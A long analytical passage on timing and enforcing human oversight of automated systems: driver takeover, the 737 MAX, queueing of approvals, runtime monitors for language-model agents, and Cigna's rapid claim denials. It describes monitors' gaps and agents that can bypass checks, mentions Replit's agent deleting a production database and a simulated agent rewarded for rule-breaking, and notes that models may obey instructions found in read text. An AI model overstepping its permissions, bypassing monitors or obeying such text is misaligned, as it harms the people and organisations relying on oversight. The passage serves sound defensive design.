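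In manual driving, participants looked at the road ahead about 75 percent of the time. One second after the request to take over, only 8 percent of their gaze was on the road, because the message on the instrument panel drew their eyes. Over the six seconds they had for the takeover, the median share of gaze on the road was 34 percent. It returned to the level of manual driving only after about 15 seconds, long after they had become responsible for the car. Regaining awareness may take longer than 15 seconds, because these were routine requests, for example before a motorway exit, and a driver may look at the road without understanding the traffic.

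In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) report two simulator experiments in which drivers' steering and speed settled eight to ten seconds after the takeover, while their heart rate and skin conductance took longer. They also describe three studies in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

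The ten-second minimum wait in UN Regulation No. 157 is long enough for most drivers to make a first input, but the drivers in Gothenburg needed about 15 seconds to look at the road as much as usual. A driver who takes over in the third second satisfies every formula about the demand but may still fail to notice that the car ahead is braking.

The distinction between first input and decision also applies to procurement, although the times in seconds don't. A manager's first input is opening the alert, and a log that records only this time doesn't show how long the manager needs to read the quote, check the budget and compare suppliers. The company should measure both intervals, from `notify` to the first input and from there to `decide`.

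### The pilot response behind the 737 MAX

Measured times can also mislead if people had an easier task in the test than in service. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines such a case, involving the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, the pilots had to follow a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included cutting off the stabiliser's electric motor with two other switches.

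Boeing's safety assessment classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed, as guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take "immediate action". Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The nose dropped, the control column became heavier and the trim wheel turned, but nothing else happened, because Boeing did not simulate the fault that might cause the activation.

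On the real flights, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS. It also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to find the one procedure that mattered among several that seemed to apply.

The pilots' first inputs were quick. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain began to counter the first nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended. The crew later appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and the flight data suggest that someone turned the motor back on shortly before the crash. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes, the last few only partly. On that aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They also countered several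 activations before the captain used the cutout switches, and they landed safely.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure.

According to CBS News, the 2020 report of the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, even though one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents recorded this, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

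Even a very high rate of timely responses can be too low. Polek (2019) reported in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* that the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes, even though it assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds. If a fault recurs often enough across a fleet and the system has no other protection, the remaining 1 percent amounts to many failed responses.

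For the purchasing agent, the corresponding mistake would be to time managers on one order at a time, with no other alerts. A currency error in the company's database might push dozens of orders over the threshold at once and set off budget warnings for each. The test should reproduce that error and everything it would make appear on the manager's screen.

### How long a case waits

Waiting is the one item in the budget that depends on the other cases. Besanson models it with a queue that specialists call M/M/c. Cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and c reviewers each take a random time that averages 1/μ. The mean wait before a review starts is

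`mean wait = P_wait ÷ (cμ − λ)`

where P_wait is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a case arrives. Besanson gives λ per agent, so a company with several agents has to add up their rates. As λ approaches the reviewers' total capacity cμ, the wait grows without limit. A company therefore can't choose its approval threshold independently of its staffing, because a lower threshold sends more orders to the same managers.

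Besanson proposes using this formula to test whether an escalation is fast enough to count as oversight. It fails if the mean wait is longer than the reversibility window. In the purchasing example, the 600-second limit takes the place of the window, although an order that hasn't been placed needs no reversing. The test correctly rejects hopelessly slow designs, but a design can pass and still be bad.

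Suppose one manager receives 0.4 orders a minute, or 24 an hour, and each review takes two minutes on average. Then μ is 0.5 reviews a minute, and the manager is busy 80 percent of the time. With a single reviewer, P_wait equals this share, so the mean wait is 0.8 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4), or 8 minutes. The design passes because this is less than ten minutes. But the review adds two minutes to the wait, so the average order takes exactly ten minutes, and many take longer.

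The same model gives the proportion. In the long run, a new order finds n others in the system with probability `(1 − λ/μ)(λ/μ)ⁿ`, and the manager then has to complete n + 1 reviews before it has a decision. If review times follow an exponential distribution, the total time does too, with rate μ − λ. The share of orders decided within T minutes is therefore

`1 − e^(−(μ−λ)T)`

With μ − λ = 0.1 and T = 10, this is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. The other 37 percent are undecided at the deadline, and for 29 percent of all orders the manager hasn't begun the review.

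| Orders per hour | Mean wait before review | Undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 minutes | 37% |
| 18 | 3 minutes | 14% |
| 12 | 1.3 minutes | 5% |
| 2.4 | 10 seconds | 1% |

A company that wants 99 percent of decisions on time can thus send this manager only about 2.4 orders an hour, which take up 8 percent of the manager's working day. It cannot reach 99.9 percent at any order rate, because 0.7 percent of reviews take more than ten minutes even when nothing else is waiting. These figures assume that the full ten minutes are available for waiting and review. If the alert takes 90 seconds of that time, the share of late decisions at 24 orders an hour rises from 37 to 43 percent.

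The formula assumes that orders arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times are exponentially distributed and don't depend on the workload, and that one manager handles the orders in sequence without breaks. If 12 orders arrive an hour and the manager takes a half-hour lunch, every order that arrives in the first 20 minutes of lunch will be late. That adds about four late orders in an eight-hour day of 96, on top of the 5 percent.

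It also assumes that late orders stay in the queue until the manager decides them. Besanson's runtime instead denies an order when its time runs out, which frees the manager for the next one. If the manager drops an order at that moment, even in the middle of a review, the share that times out falls to

`(1 − ρ)e^(−(μ−λ)T) ÷ (1 − ρe^(−(μ−λ)T))`

where ρ is λ/μ. At 24 orders an hour this gives 10 percent instead of 37, at 12 an hour it gives 3 percent, and the 99 percent target allows about three orders an hour. None of the refused orders is a safety problem, since the agent buys nothing without approval. But at the higher rate, the software rather than a manager settles one large order in ten, in a design that passed the test on mean waiting time.

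### Slow reviews and rework

Exponential review times are convenient for the mathematics, but real ones may be much more uneven. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula for a single reviewer that accepts any distribution:

`mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × mean review time`

Here v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. Two groups of orders with the same average review time can therefore produce very different queues. In the table below, reviews take two minutes on average.

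| Review times | v | Mean wait at 12 orders an hour | Mean wait at 24 orders an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 minutes | 0 | 0.7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% take 1 minute, 5% take 21 minutes | 4.75 | 3.8 minutes | 23 minutes |

With a few very slow reviews, the wait at 24 orders an hour is almost three times as long as in the exponential case, because one difficult order holds up everything behind it. The design now fails Besanson's test. A company that knows only its managers' average review time can't tell which row applies.

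Bartolucci and Vivo study workflows where an AI system quickly drafts work and a person checks it. Most drafts take little human time, but some errors get past the check and return later as rework. In their numerical example, doing a task by hand takes an hour with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of drafts come back and take an average of two hours and 20 minutes more. The AI route is faster on average, at 0.85 hours per task, but it produces longer queues when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the mean wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without.

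At higher loads the result reverses, because saving even a little time per task matters a lot to a team that is close to its limit. If 1.05 tasks arrive per hour, a team working manually can't keep up, but it can if it uses AI drafts for at least 32 percent of tasks. AI drafts help in this way only if checking and rework together take less human time than doing the task manually.

A procurement manager who reads an AI-written summary of each order could face the same trade-off. Suppose reviews still average two minutes, but one approved order in ten turns out to be wrong and takes another ten minutes of the manager's time. The average order then takes the manager three minutes. At 24 orders an hour, that is 72 minutes of work per hour, so the queue grows without limit unless orders time out. If the accounts department deals with the wrong orders instead, the extra time doesn't show up in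 the manager's queue, but the company still spends it.

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration and have no data from a real workplace. They note that the variance is the hardest quantity to measure because it depends on rare cases. A week of logs may contain none of the slow reviews that determine the queue.

### When cases arrive together

All these calculations assume that one case doesn't make another more likely. Bunched arrivals lengthen the queue much as uneven review times do. An approximation that Bartolucci and Vivo also discuss replaces the 1 in (1 + v)/2 with the equivalent of v for the times between arrivals. If that value is 4 instead of 1 and review times are exponential, the mean wait at 24 orders an hour rises from 8 to about 20 minutes.

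An outage can be worse than any such adjustment allows for, because it can make every vehicle in a fleet ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure across nearly a third of San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars stopped mid-ride.

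The stopped cars then blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when remote assistance treats each car separately. The order in which cars are handled matters as well as the length of the queue, and a first-come, first-served model leaves this out.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main technical response was to lower λ in the model by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

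### Changing the load, the staff or the deadline

A company whose reviews don't fit its time budget has several options, and the queueing model roughly estimates the effect of each. The table starts from one manager who receives 24 orders an hour and spends two minutes reviewing each. It assumes that late orders stay in the queue.

| Change | Undecided at the deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Extend the deadline to 20 minutes | 14% |
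| Escalate half as many orders | 5% |
| Add a second manager who shares the queue | 1.2% |
| Halve the average review time | 0.2% |

Faster reviews score best because the formula includes only review time. A manager can halve that time with better information or by reading less, and reading less is easier under pressure.

A system can escalate fewer cases, meaning send fewer of them to a human, without adding staff. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest escalation rate is below 100%, because each case tires the reviewer. One way to reduce escalations is to use an agent that knows the company's rules and proposes fewer orders that break them. Another is to raise the escalation threshold, but then nobody reviews the orders just below it.

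Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how far a company can go in this direction:

`share reviewed ≥ (target − agent's accuracy) ÷ (agent's error rate × share of errors caught)`

If an agent is right 55 percent of the time, reviewers catch 65 percent of its errors and the company wants 80 percent of results to be correct, people must review at least 85 percent of the output. A good agent can need just as much review if the target is high. With 95 percent accuracy, the same catch rate and a target of 98 percent, people must review 92 percent. This calculation assumes that reviewed outputs contain errors at the average rate, so a company that can identify the riskier outputs in advance needs fewer reviews.

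The right number may also depend on how busy the reviewers are. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) gives each escalated task a fixed cost plus a delay cost that rises faster as the queue gets longer. The same order can therefore be worth a manager's time when the queue is short but not when it is long. Escalating orders according to workload may be efficient, but it is incompatible with a rule that every order of 50,000 euros or more needs a human decision.

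Adding reviewers leaves the rule unchanged. Besanson argues that halving the escalations helps a saturated queue more than adding staff does, but this depends on the size of the team. With one manager, adding a second helps more than halving the orders, as the table shows. With five managers who are each busy 80 percent of the time, halving the orders cuts the mean wait from 66 seconds to about 2, while adding a sixth manager cuts it only to 17.

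Slowing the system also reduces the load. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of software teams, the expected number of escalations is proportional to the work agents complete, so slower agents produce fewer questions. The number of escalations per unit of work rises as the code accumulates unresolved problems, so an overloaded team may face more questions for the same amount of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the review load per person and risk level. Above that limit, the system has to introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

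A company can do this by allowing the agent only one open order at a time. The manager then never has a queue, and only the 0.7 percent of orders with very long reviews miss the deadline. But the purchases don't get any faster, because they wait inside the agent before `propose` starts the formula's clock. The company should measure that delay too.

Slowing a vehicle down gives the human more time. A car that detects an obstacle 360 metres ahead reaches it in 10 seconds at 130 km/h and in 16 seconds at 80 km/h. The drivers in Gothenburg were looking at the road normally again after 15 seconds, which is before the car would reach the obstacle at 80 km/h but not at 130 km/h.

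At 24 orders an hour, the deadline must be lengthened to 46 minutes for one manager to decide 99 percent of orders in time. With an approval gate, the company can make this change itself if it can tolerate the delay. If the agent buys first, the supplier has to agree to a longer cancellation period.

If none of this is enough, Besanson recommends blocking the action instead of escalating it. He also suggests tightening the escalation rule so that cases reach people earlier, but he says a tighter rule raises λ and lengthens the wait, so this helps only if the extra warning time exceeds the extra delay. Blocking does not lengthen the wait, but employees then have to place large orders without the agent.

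## Enforcing the deadline while the system runs

Even in a well-staffed company, some orders will reach 600 seconds without a decision. A program that monitors the running system has to detect each of these orders and act on it.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor for `G(act_i → F≤600 decide_i)` can run a small automaton for each order i. The automaton reads events as they occur and starts a timer when the agent acts.

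| State | What happens | Next state | Verdict on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | `act` occurs, and the timer starts at 0 | Waiting | Undecided |
| Waiting | `decide` occurs at 600 seconds or earlier | Decided | Satisfied |
| Waiting | The timer passes 600 seconds | Missed | Violated |

The timer has to run independently of events. Suppose the agent proposes an order at 17:50 and does nothing more until 9:00 the next morning. A monitor that ran only when an event arrived would detect the missed deadline 15 hours late.

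ContrAgent, the software in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), keeps only the part of the formula that the run has yet to satisfy and rewrites it after each event, which avoids building the whole automaton. For a three-second limit, this would turn `F≤3 decide` into `F≤2 decide` after a second without a decision, then into `F≤1 decide`, `F≤0 decide` and finally "false". The work per event doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the software can report a violation late, because two remaining requirements, such as those in `F approve ∧ G ¬approve`, may contradict each other without simplifying to "false".

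ContrAgent uses a version of LTL for finite traces, which assumes that an agent's session eventually ends. This gives the response pattern without a deadline, `G(act → F decide)`, a definite verdict. If the session ends before the decision comes, the agent has violated the rule. For an agent that runs all year, this verdict comes too late to be useful.

### Acting before the deadline

Even a perfect timer reports a missed deadline only after second 600, when nothing can repair it. Monitors usually prevent violations by refusing an event, such as an `execute` without approval. They can't prevent a missed deadline this way, because it happens through time passing and there is no event to refuse.

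The monitor therefore has to produce an event of its own, such as `timeout` or `reverse`, and enforce the weaker formula that accepts this event in place of a decision. The latest moment at which it can start is

`deadline − longest time the fallback takes − longest delay in the monitor`

If the agent buys first and the supplier needs 60 seconds to confirm a cancellation, as in the earlier example, the cancellation request has to go out by 540 seconds. A monitor that checks its timers every five seconds, on a server that can delay the request by another ten, has to set its timer for 525 seconds. An approval at 550 seconds would satisfy the original formula but arrive after the cancellation request, so the managers' screen should show a deadline of 525 seconds. With an approval gate, the monitor only has to mark the order as refused, which takes almost no time, so managers can have nearly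 the full ten minutes.

### One order through SARC

Besanson builds the approval gate and the timeout into SARC. Each rule in SARC has a source, a class, a condition, a place where the runtime checks it and a response. The source of the ten-minute rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. The company and its lawyers choose the 50,000 euros and the 600 seconds, since the Act specifies neither.

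Suppose the agent proposes an order for 62,000 euros. The runtime checks the order at a "pre-action gate", before anything reaches the purchasing software. It first tests the hard constraints, which allow no exceptions, and then the rules that call for a human. The ten-minute rule applies if

`tool = create_po and amount ≥ 50000`

A program can evaluate this condition within milliseconds. Besanson advises against asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable, because the check would then be as unpredictable as the agent. Here the condition holds, so the runtime suspends the order and passes it to an "escalation router", which sends it to the procurement managers.

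| Outcome | What the runtime does |
|---|---|
| A manager approves | Checks the remaining rules, then places the order |
| A manager denies | Asks the model for a new plan |
| A manager changes the order | Runs all the checks again on the changed order |
| 600 seconds pass | Denies the order and ends the agent's run |

Two further components check the tool while it runs and the result afterwards. The later check can't prevent the order, but it can slow down or stop the next one.

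With the published pseudocode, an approval may not lead to a purchase for hours. In the sample specification, an order from a supplier that the company has known for less than 90 days also needs a review by a second group, which has four hours. The runtime handles the approval and review rules one after the other. The specification treats purchase-order data as out of date after 60 seconds, but the pseudocode doesn't reload the data after a wait. The purchasing software does check at the time of purchase that the supplier is verified and not under sanctions.

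A manager who cuts the order from 62,000 to 55,000 euros triggers the rule again, because the new amount is still above the threshold. The changed order goes back to the managers with a new 600-second deadline. After a refusal, the pseudocode neither advances the step counter nor adds the refusal to the model's input. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input would therefore propose the same order forever. A timeout has a larger effect than a refusal because it ends the whole run, including work unrelated to the order.

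The sample specification also gives procurement two managers and an average review time of six minutes. If review times follow the exponential distribution that Besanson assumes, 19 percent of reviews take more than ten minutes even when no other order is waiting, and the runtime would deny those orders.

### The simulated test

Besanson tested SARC in a simulation with 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. The agent's reward was the amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rules. Orders above 50,000 euros needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and heavy spending within 24 hours was meant to slow the agent down. The table gives the averages per run for SARC and four simpler methods. The "policy engine" is a general-purpose program that evaluates access rules.

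| Method | Large orders placed without approval | New suppliers without review | Spending overruns | Cases sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Filter on the model's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| Policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

On large orders, SARC did no better than an ordinary workflow rule. Its clearest advantage, 89.5 percent fewer spending overruns than the policy engine, came from a slowdown that no other method had in the simulation. Besanson says a policy engine with the same slowdown should achieve a similar result. SARC also sent about 26 more cases per run to a human than the policy engine did, nearly the number of large orders. The policy engine apparently blocked those orders outright, while SARC let a manager decide.

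The simulation didn't test the deadline. Besanson reports no figures for late answers, timeouts or the quality of managers' decisions. He chose the processing delays, such as 21 milliseconds per step for SARC, instead of measuring them. The simulation also included no attacks on the agent.

In a second experiment, Besanson made the checks unreliable. When the rule missed 10 percent of large orders and enforcement failed 5 percent of the time, 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. He concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks, not on how often the agent could break the rule. The experiment can't establish this because he varied only the errors. The results are close to the 26.8 large orders per run multiplied by the probability that a check fails, so a company with twice as many large orders should expect about twice as many violations.

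### What a timeout should do

SARC requires the runtime to deny an order if no manager answers in time. Besanson argues that if the runtime approved such orders, the rule would have no effect under heavy load, when the company most needs it. Approval by default would also give an agent that gains by spending, like the simulated one, an incentive to propose large orders while managers are busy or asleep.

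The costs alone don't always favour denial. Let p be the share of invalid orders among those that nobody answered. Approving all of them is cheaper than denying all of them if

`p × cost of placing an invalid order < (1 − p) × cost of blocking a valid one`

The sample specification sets these costs at 50 and 1, so approval would be cheaper if p were below 1/51, or about 2 percent. But p may rise once the agent's reward depends on which orders go unanswered. A company that measured p under a denial default can't assume p would be the same under an approval default.

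The formula also uses a single value for the harm of blocking an order, although that harm can vary greatly between orders. If an order for office furniture is denied, an employee can usually place it the next morning. If a warehouse has one day's stock of a part left, denying an order for more may stop production. Denial is a safe default only if leaving things as they are is safe, and for some actions it isn't. A security agent may ask at night for permission to disconnect an infected server, and if nobody answers, denying the request by default lets the infection spread.

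Besanson's list of high-risk uses includes systems that control access to essential services, and he recommends sending every refusal of such a service to a human. If the human doesn't answer, the runtime blocks the refusal, but the applicant still doesn't receive the service.

For actions like these, the company needs a fallback that limits the harm of waiting without doing everything the agent asked for. The purchasing agent could ask the supplier to reserve the part for a day, or buy one day's supply within a limit managers approved in advance. The security agent could disconnect the server from the internet but leave it running. This is oversight in what Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode, because people choose the response before the event.

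### Ordering rules for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents has focused on the order of actions rather than on deadlines. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call against temporal rules. ContrAgent does the same with temporal-logic formulas. *Guarded Commits* does not use temporal logic, but its design centres on human approval.

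| | Agent-C (December 2025) | ContrAgent (September 2026) | *Guarded Commits* (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Predicates such as `Before` and `After` | LTL on finite traces | Four conditions on each approval |
| Human decision | Output of a tool | Output of a tool, or a permission | Record in a ledger |
| Deadline for the decision | No | No, but a rule can use elapsed time | No |
| Enforcement | Rejects the call and has the model try again | Blocks or redirects the call, or escalates it to a human | Only one component can carry out the action, and it requires a valid approval |

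In Agent-C, an approval gate for the purchasing agent might look like this:

`Before(create_po(order=i, amount=m), m >= 50000, f:ask_manager(order=j), i == j && output(f) == "approved")`

Before the agent creates an order of 50,000 euros or more, it must have asked a manager about the same order and received the answer "approved". The rule must check the answer as well as the call to `ask_manager`, because the agent makes every tool call itself and could otherwise buy after a refusal.

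Agent-C is less useful if the agent buys before asking a manager. Its `After` predicate can't refer to the output of a later call, because that output doesn't exist yet. A rule can therefore make the agent ask a manager after each purchase but can't require an answer. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had the same gap, since it required the weapon to "seek" input but not to receive it.

Agent-C checks a proposed call by translating the rules, the run so far and the call into a logical formula. A solver then determines whether any continuation could still comply with the rules. If none could, the model generates another call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can restart generation from the beginning of the rejected call, while commercial models need a new prompt.

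Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The 100 percent follows almost directly from the design, because Agent-C never executes a call that the solver rejects. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative. It rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

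ContrAgent's rules combine LTL operators with simple tests, such as whether the agent called a tool or whether an amount is below a limit. Xiao and colleagues separate what the agent must guarantee from what it may assume about its environment, which includes the human. In a test on written procedures in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, ContrAgent correctly blocked 98 percent of forbidden tasks. Putting the procedure in the agent's prompt instead blocked 94 percent, and the agent with no safeguard blocked 32 percent. But the agent completed only 64 percent of permitted tasks with the prompt, compared with 90 percent under ContrAgent and 91 percent with no safeguard. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent.

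The four conditions in *Guarded Commits* apply just before the workflow does something irreversible. The run must have passed through the required approval. The approval must belong to the policy version in force when the transaction began. The action must match a digital fingerprint of what the human approved. If the workflow reuses an earlier decision, the circumstances and the reviewer's credentials must still qualify. A human may also edit the action, in which case the record contains fingerprints of the original, the change and the result. A manager who cut an order to 55,000 euros would approve the new version by making the edit, without the second review that SARC's pseudocode requires.

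The evidence for this design comes from synthetic plans and old records, not from a working approval system. A validator correctly accepted or rejected all 999 synthetic plans, including some that lacked a required approval. Replaying 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance reproduced the correct fingerprint wherever the record contained the approved material. The replay also showed that skipping reviews can be risky. One rule exempted short, apparently low-risk translations, but in about 63 percent of the additional cases it exempted, the outcome differed from the human's recorded decision.

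None of these systems can enforce the ten-minute rule by itself. Each runs its check when the agent tries to do something, so a manager's silence doesn't trigger one. ContrAgent can test how much time has passed since an earlier event, which could block a purchase made more than an hour after its approval. Xiao and colleagues treat this test as a software addition outside their formal model. A company that uses any of these systems still needs a separate timer and a fallback, as in SARC.

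### How products ask for approval

Most products use simpler methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 of them as of April 2026. Of these, 15 ask for approval at run time, 16 let users set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may use, and 14 accept written rules. Many products combine these methods.

Approval at run time is usually a prompt before a sensitive action. A single programming task in Claude Code can produce dozens of prompts, for file changes, commands and calls to other services. Products reduce these by offering an "always allow" button or by automatically approving whatever the agent does inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access. In the purchasing example, "always allow" would remove the order's identifier from the formula, so one `approve` would cover every later order. Permissions therefore tend to grow, and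 the survey found only two products that let users narrow them again. It traces the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access during a development task.

A separate program enforces Claude Code's list of forbidden commands, but its `CLAUDE.md` file only gives the model instructions. The model may instead follow contrary instructions in text it reads while working. A company that wrote the ten-minute rule into such a file would be relying on the model to follow it.

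### What the guarantee rests on

A monitor can guarantee the approval gate and the timeout only if every purchase passes through the monitor. SARC therefore forbids any path around its checks, and *Guarded Commits*, like Gu and Zhu, withholds the necessary credential from the agent. Many programming agents don't meet this condition. According to *Guarded Commits*, Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically leave the user's credentials accessible to the commands they run.

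The rules must also cover the right events. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs, their rules caught about 75 percent. Recognizing the most important event perfectly would have added only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses came from gaps in the rules. The purchasing agent, for example, might have a second tool that extends existing contracts. If the rule mentions only `create_po`, an extension worth 80,000 euros never starts the deadline timer.

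If the router and the purchasing software run on separate computers, their clocks may differ. If the purchasing software's clock is three seconds slow, it might accept an approval at 601 seconds, after the router has denied the order. To prevent this, the company can use a single clock to check the deadline and allow only one final outcome per order, whichever of `decide` and `timeout` the system records first. It should also store the deadline on disk, because a timer held only in memory disappears when the program restarts.

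Finally, the agent must place the same order that the manager approved. A fingerprint detects a changed quantity or price, but it doesn't prevent a duplicate. If the connection fails just after the software sends an order, the software can't determine whether the supplier received it. In *Guarded Commits*, the software retries with a key derived from the approval record, so the supplier's system can recognise the second message as a repeat if it supports such keys.

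### Logs as evidence

Even if all these conditions hold, the company must be able to show afterwards that they did. SARC includes a program that compares a finished log with the specification. For each action, it checks that the runtime evaluated every applicable rule at a suitable point and gave the prescribed response, and that the log records who acted and under whose authority. The program found no discrepancies in the 50 simulated runs, but it can't detect actions that were never logged.

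Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can meet part of a legal duty to keep records without showing that oversight was effective. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, while Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene. A log that contains only actions, times and permissions can't show whether a person was able to intervene, because that depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so.

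More generally, Janssen argues that a record can be used to answer a legal question about particular events only if it assigns the events to the categories the law uses and includes the relations between them on which the answer depends. A tamper-proof log can lack both the categories and the relations, and adding more entries of the same kind doesn't supply them.

Suppose the purchasing agent's log has `propose` at 0 seconds and `timeout` at 600. The managers may have had nearly ten minutes to respond, or only ten seconds if the alert reached them at 590. Besanson's sample specification lists fields for this rule, including the authority behind the action and the manager's decision, but not when the alert arrived. A company that wants to show its managers could have intervened should record this time, along with who was on duty and whether that person was allowed to deny the order.

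Janssen presents these contents as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can look complete and still be false. He doesn't claim that the AI Act prescribes a particular format. He plans to test the argument by giving three groups of experts the same cases with different kinds of records. If the experts with only a plain log answered the questions about relations as well as those with the full record, his criterion would be false or trivial for such cases. He has not yet reported results.

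## Decisions made in time without real review

A log can record when each alert reached the procurement managers, who was on duty, what authority they had, and that they decided within 600 seconds. The managers may still have approved every order without reading it. The best-known dispute over such decisions concerns doctors at a US health insurer.

### The Cigna claims

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a process at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares each bill with Cigna's list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify paying for them. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000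 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. If the doctors signed in batches, the 1.2-second average is just the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, and they may not have looked at any single claim for even a second. All 300,000 denials would still satisfy a formula that required a doctor's decision on each flagged claim.

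Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals is weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

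Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement on its claims review process, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, runs after treatment and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. The company describes the software as simple code matching without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and says medical directors review claims whose codes don't match.

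The 94 percent are claims that no doctor needs to see, so the figure doesn't show how carefully the doctors examined the rest. Cigna's better argument is that the task is simple and confirming that a bill lacks a listed diagnosis takes little time. But the letter to van Terheyden called his test "not medically necessary", and the outside reviewer needed his record to judge that.

Patients sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California had to treat most of their allegations as true in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The court rejected a reading that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" and doubted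 that a doctor could oversee the software at 1.2 seconds per claim. But it dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and held that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because Cigna had presented unrebutted evidence that their insurance claims hadn't gone through that process.

The parties still dispute how the doctors worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, reports that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and proposes that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action is under way in Connecticut.

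### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it. Approval fatigue is the decline in care as someone answers many requests, most of them harmless. A manager who approves orders can show automation bias on the first one of the day, whereas fatigue develops over a long series of them.

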